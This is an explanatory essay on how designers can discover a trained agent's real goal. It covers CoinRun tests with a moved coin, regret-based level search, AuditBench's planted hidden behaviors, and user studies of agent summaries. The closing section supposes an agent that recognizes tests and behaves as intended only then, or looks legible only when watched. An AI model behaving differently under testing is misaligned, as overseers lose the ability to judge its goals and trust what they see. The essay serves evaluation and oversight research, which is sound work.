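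The outcome of the missing experiment is hard to predict. Two goals that produce the same behavior earn the same legibility bonus, but which one the agent learns isn't random. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favor goals that are simpler to learn or that bring more frequent rewards, and a bonus could affect either. If the coin's height varied between levels, for example, the network would have to locate the coin on the screen to earn a bonus for lining up with it early, which might make "get the coin" easier to learn. A bonus that the agent could earn by running right a little faster would probably strengthen the wrong goal.

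## Tests that place a trained agent where its possible goals conflict

Designers can learn about an agent's goal by putting it in a situation where its possible goals call for different actions, for example by swapping the two bottles or moving the coin. This doesn't require changing the agent or rewarding it for being readable.

### What one moved coin reveals

After any number of ordinary levels, the observer of the CoinRun agent still gives "go right" a probability of 0.1. Now someone puts the coin on a high ledge halfway through the level, where an agent running right won't touch it. Assume that an agent with either goal does what that goal demands 95% of the time. If the agent runs past the coin,

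odds of "go right" = (0.1 ÷ 0.9) × (0.95 ÷ 0.05) = 2.1

which is a probability of 0.68. If it ignores the coin in a second level, the odds grow by another factor of 19 and the probability reaches 0.98.

The second step assumes the two misses are independent, but an agent that wants the coin and can't jump high enough would miss it on every ledge. The second level should therefore put the coin somewhere easier to reach.

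Random placement gives weaker evidence because an agent that only goes right picks up many coins by accident. If it picks up 55.5% of them, the rate from the replication in *CoinRun*, one missed coin raises the probability of "go right" to only 0.50, and one collected coin lowers it to only 0.06.

### Rival goals that nobody has listed

This works only because "go right" was on the observer's list. If she had given it a probability of zero, Bayes' rule would have kept it at zero. She would probably have decided that the agent was clumsy, and she would have had little reason to move the coin in the first place.

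A test can also distinguish between some possible goals but not others. If "go right" and "go to the wall" each start with a probability of 0.05, seeing the agent ignore the coin twice raises both to 0.49, because an agent with either goal would run past the coin. Langosco and colleagues could tell these two goals apart only by letting the agent pass through the wall.

One way around the problem is to search for situations where the agent does badly, without naming the goal responsible. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a level non-distinguishing if every best way of pursuing the unintended goal is also a best way of pursuing the intended one. In a distinguishing level, at least one of the best ways of pursuing the unintended goal falls short on the intended goal by more than a chosen margin. An agent's regret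 in a level is the expected reward of the best possible agent minus the agent's own expected reward. In an ordinary CoinRun level, an agent that goes right has almost no regret. With the coin on the ledge, its regret is nearly the whole value of the coin. A program that looks for levels with high regret will therefore end up moving the coin, even if nobody has specified "go right" as a possible goal.

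Abdel Sadek and colleagues use such a program during training. They prove that if levels that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one make up at most a share ε of training, an agent with the wrong goal can come within ε of the best average reward (on a scale from 0 to 1), so ordinary training may produce such an agent. If training instead minimizes regret (the shortfall from the best possible reward) in the worst mix of levels and gets within ε of the minimum, the agent stays within ε of the best reward in any mix of those levels. In their grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods prevented goal misgeneralization more often than ordinary training did, but not always.

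The search needs a program that can generate levels that reveal the agent's goal, and a reward that is correct in those levels. If the reward came from people's approval, an agent that only appeared to grasp an object would have low regret, and the search would miss the failure. Once the agent has trained on these levels, its behavior in them no longer shows what it would do somewhere unfamiliar.

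*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) describes a test that requires specifying only the intended goal, which in CoinRun is getting the coin. The test checks whether the agent changes its behavior when it is certain to get the coin anyway. The usual CoinRun agent still continues to the end of the level, so it did not intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places stops heading for the end if someone puts a coin directly in front of it, so it did intend to get the coin. The test can rule out a goal, but it doesn't identify the goal the agent has instead.

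With language models, researchers have begun to automate the search for hypotheses as well. *AuditBench* (2026) is a collection of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors that the researchers planted. An AI agent questions a model over several turns, using tools the researchers provide, and then guesses the behavior. Some tools could produce accurate hypotheses, but the agent did not always make good use of them, so confirming a hypothesis apparently takes a different skill from forming one.

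### Early methods for choosing what to show people

In 2017 and 2018, researchers developed several ways of choosing which examples of an agent's behavior to show people. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) used a simulated self-driving car whose objective was a weighted sum of five quantities, including its closeness to another car, its acceleration and its distance from the lane it was supposed to reach. A car alone on a highway stays in its lane whatever the weights are, so a passenger learns nothing about its priorities. When the car needs to enter a lane where there is another car, it speeds up and cuts in if it is aggressive, or brakes and merges behind if it is defensive.

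The method models a person who updates her beliefs about the weights after each example:

P(weights | examples) ∝ P(weights) × P(example 1 | weights) × P(example 2 | weights) × …

The program chooses up to ten examples from 21,216 possible traffic situations, each time adding the one that most raises the probability the person assigns to the true weights. A perfect reasoner needed only one example, because she would reject any weights for which the car's path was not exactly the best one. Real people can't judge paths that precisely. In the most successful model, the person keeps every set of weights whose best path looks similar enough to the one she saw.

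To test the examples, the researchers showed people six new situations with four possible paths in each and asked which path fitted the car's driving style. Each answer's score was the person's confidence from 1 to 7, made negative if the answer was wrong. Among the 161 people who passed an attention check, examples chosen with the most successful model worked better than the single example chosen for a perfect reasoner (p = 0.025). That p-value somewhat overstates the evidence, because the researchers picked the best of five approximate models after seeing the results. The same examples were not significantly better than random ones, which the researchers tested on 28 more people (p = 0.23).

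The variety of the examples made a difference, but their number did not. People who had seen the car merge in front of another car, but never behind one, expected it always to merge in front. When the right answer was to merge behind, they did worse than people who had seen neither maneuver. Huang and colleagues then made sure the examples covered every type of maneuver and tested this combined method on another 53 people. It beat random examples, but the result was barely significant (p = 0.049, uncorrected for multiple comparisons).

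The program needs the true weights to choose its examples, so the method explains an objective the designers already know. It also assumes that the person seeing the examples knows which features matter. Someone who never thought of position as a feature would not learn from these examples that an agent just moves to the right.

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, dropped the requirement to know the objective. They showed people what a trained agent does in the states where its choice of action matters most. In reinforcement learning, Q(s, a) is the total reward an agent expects if it takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. A state is critical if

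highest Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t

where t is a threshold the designer sets. On an empty highway, most small steering movements lead to about the same outcome. If the car in front brakes hard, they don't.

The researchers first tested this with 72 people and the video game Pong, using hand-built sets of critical states, most with a deliberate flaw. People clearly lost trust when an example showed the wrong action, but not when an important state was missing from the set, although a missing state also suggests that the agent has failed to learn something. Each group had only about 12 people, so the study could have missed smaller effects, but it makes sense that a visible mistake is easier to spot than an absent example.

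In the main study, 60 people judged two trained driving policies. The policies crashed about equally often (once in 700 and once in 640 time steps), but the less trained policy failed in some simple traffic situations. People who had seen ten critical states of each policy were significantly more inclined to take control from the less trained one (p = 0.001). People who had watched a minute of ordinary driving or seen randomly selected states made no such distinction. However, those who saw critical states were also less inclined to take over from either policy, even the less trained one.

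*HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) used a similar measure, the difference between the highest and lowest Q-values in a state, to select clips for short video summaries of agents playing Ms. Pac-Man. Each summary had five clips from 50 simulated games. In two experiments with 40 and 48 people, participants chose which of two agents should play for them and earned a bonus for picking the better one. In the first, their odds of choosing correctly were about 12 times as high with the highlights as with clips from the start of a game, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. A version that avoided similar clips helped further when the two agents were hard to tell apart. Participants weren't reliably more confident when they were more accurate. In one comparison, they chose better with highlights than with random clips but felt no surer, and Amir and Amir suspect that viewers don't realize what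 a summary leaves out.

Both measures of importance come from the agent's own estimates of reward, which is a serious weakness if the agent has learned the wrong goal. Since the CoinRun agent's estimates hardly responded to the coin, a summary would probably show it jumping over monsters, which makes equal sense whether its goal is to get the coin or to go right. If the clips came from the training levels, they couldn't include a moved coin.

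Summaries made separately for two agents can also hide a difference between them. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents may consider the same states important and act alike in them, even if one is much better overall, so it selects states where the agents disagree. Selecting such states is similar to testing an agent where its possible goals conflict, but it requires a second agent for comparison.

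### People who were sure and wrong

Recent experiments have found mixed results on how well people use such evidence. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) had 280 people correct an agent that collected colored balls and avoided lava on a grid. After each of five rounds, a program replaced the agent with an updated one, which could be better or worse. One group compared the old and new agents on the board where they had given their corrections. Another group compared them on the board where the two agents' scores differed most.

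When the update had made the agent worse on average over 18 boards, the group that saw the most different board chose correctly 72.7% of the time. The group that saw the familiar board chose correctly only 42.0% of the time, so they mostly accepted harmful updates, even though the researchers had warned everyone that this could happen. The two groups were about equally satisfied with what they had seen (4.90 and 4.98 out of 7), and the people who saw the familiar board agreed more strongly that it showed how their feedback had changed the agent. It did show the change on that board, but they could learn little from it about the agent's behavior on the others.

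Solomon and colleagues could pick the revealing board because they had the correct scoring rule. Their participants also knew the rule and only had to say which agent served it better. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) asked people to identify the goal itself. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life as fast as possible. Each of 100 people saw four kinds of explanation and answered four questions about each, choosing from the four goals, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

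| What people saw | Correct answers | Answers marked "confident" or "very confident" | Correct among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 68% | 57% |
| Forecast of its rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 45% | 37% |
| Description of its next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% |
| Map of what influenced its next action | 22.5% | 47% | 24% |

Across all four kinds, people felt confident about 859 of their 1,600 answers, and 62% of those answers were wrong. When people had the description of the next action, their 48 "very confident" answers were right only 21% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

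Watching videos of the agent worked best, but not equally well for every goal. People recognized the agent that sought energy pills and ghosts 69% of the time but the dot eater just 41% of the time, often mistaking it for the pill seeker. An agent that crosses the maze to reach a pill eats dots on the way, much as an agent that goes right collects coins. The researchers had not chosen the situations to separate the goals, so the result shows how well people do with fairly ordinary examples. Participants also picked from four options that included the true goal, and a real observer may not have such a list.

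A better-liked explanation isn't necessarily more useful. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) compared video highlights with summaries written by a language model. They asked 192 people to match each summary to one of three agents. Three-quarters preferred the text, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the two formats for any agent, although for one agent, people who read the text were significantly more confident.

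How a real robot fails can be more informative than how often it fails. Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, recruited 112 people to judge robots on 16 household tasks. Participants used success rates much as experts would, but they also valued descriptions of failures. A 20% success rate at picking up a green bottle doesn't show whether the robot usually drops it or neatly picks up another bottle. A robot that drops the bottle lacks skill, while one that picks up another may have the wrong goal.

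None of these studies had people watch an agent in a situation chosen to separate two goals, as the observer does with the moved coin, and say which goal the agent has.

### Costs, requirements and agents that recognize a test

Legible motion makes the robot's reaches longer every time, and as long as the green bottle stays on the right, observers can't use it to tell whether the goal is "the green bottle" or "the bottle on the right". Swapping the bottles once gives odds of 19 to 1 between those two goals, under the same 95% assumption, without making the hand's everyday reaches any longer. But people have to think of the situation, set it up and watch, which is easy in a video game but can be expensive or dangerous with a car.

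A designer needs to know an agent's actual goal to make its motion truthfully legible, but can test the agent without knowing that goal, given either a list of candidate goals or a reward that is correct in unusual situations.

A test also relies on the agent behaving as it would if nobody were testing it. A coin on an odd ledge is unusual, and a capable agent might take it as a sign of a test. Suppose an agent whose goal is "go right" fetches the coin whenever it recognizes a test, again with 95% reliability. The observer starts at 0.10 for "go right" and takes this possibility into account:

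| Share of tests the agent recognizes | Probability of "go right" after it ignores the coin | Probability of "go right" after it fetches the coin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.006 |
| Half | 0.53 | 0.055 |
| All | 0.10 | 0.10 |

If the agent recognizes half of the tests, a failed test is still strong evidence, but a passed one loses most of its value. Five passes in a row would lower the probability to about 0.004, if the agent recognizes each test independently of the others. If it recognizes every test, no number of passes helps. Legible motion doesn't protect against such an agent either, because it could make the same expressive movements whenever it expected someone to be watching.
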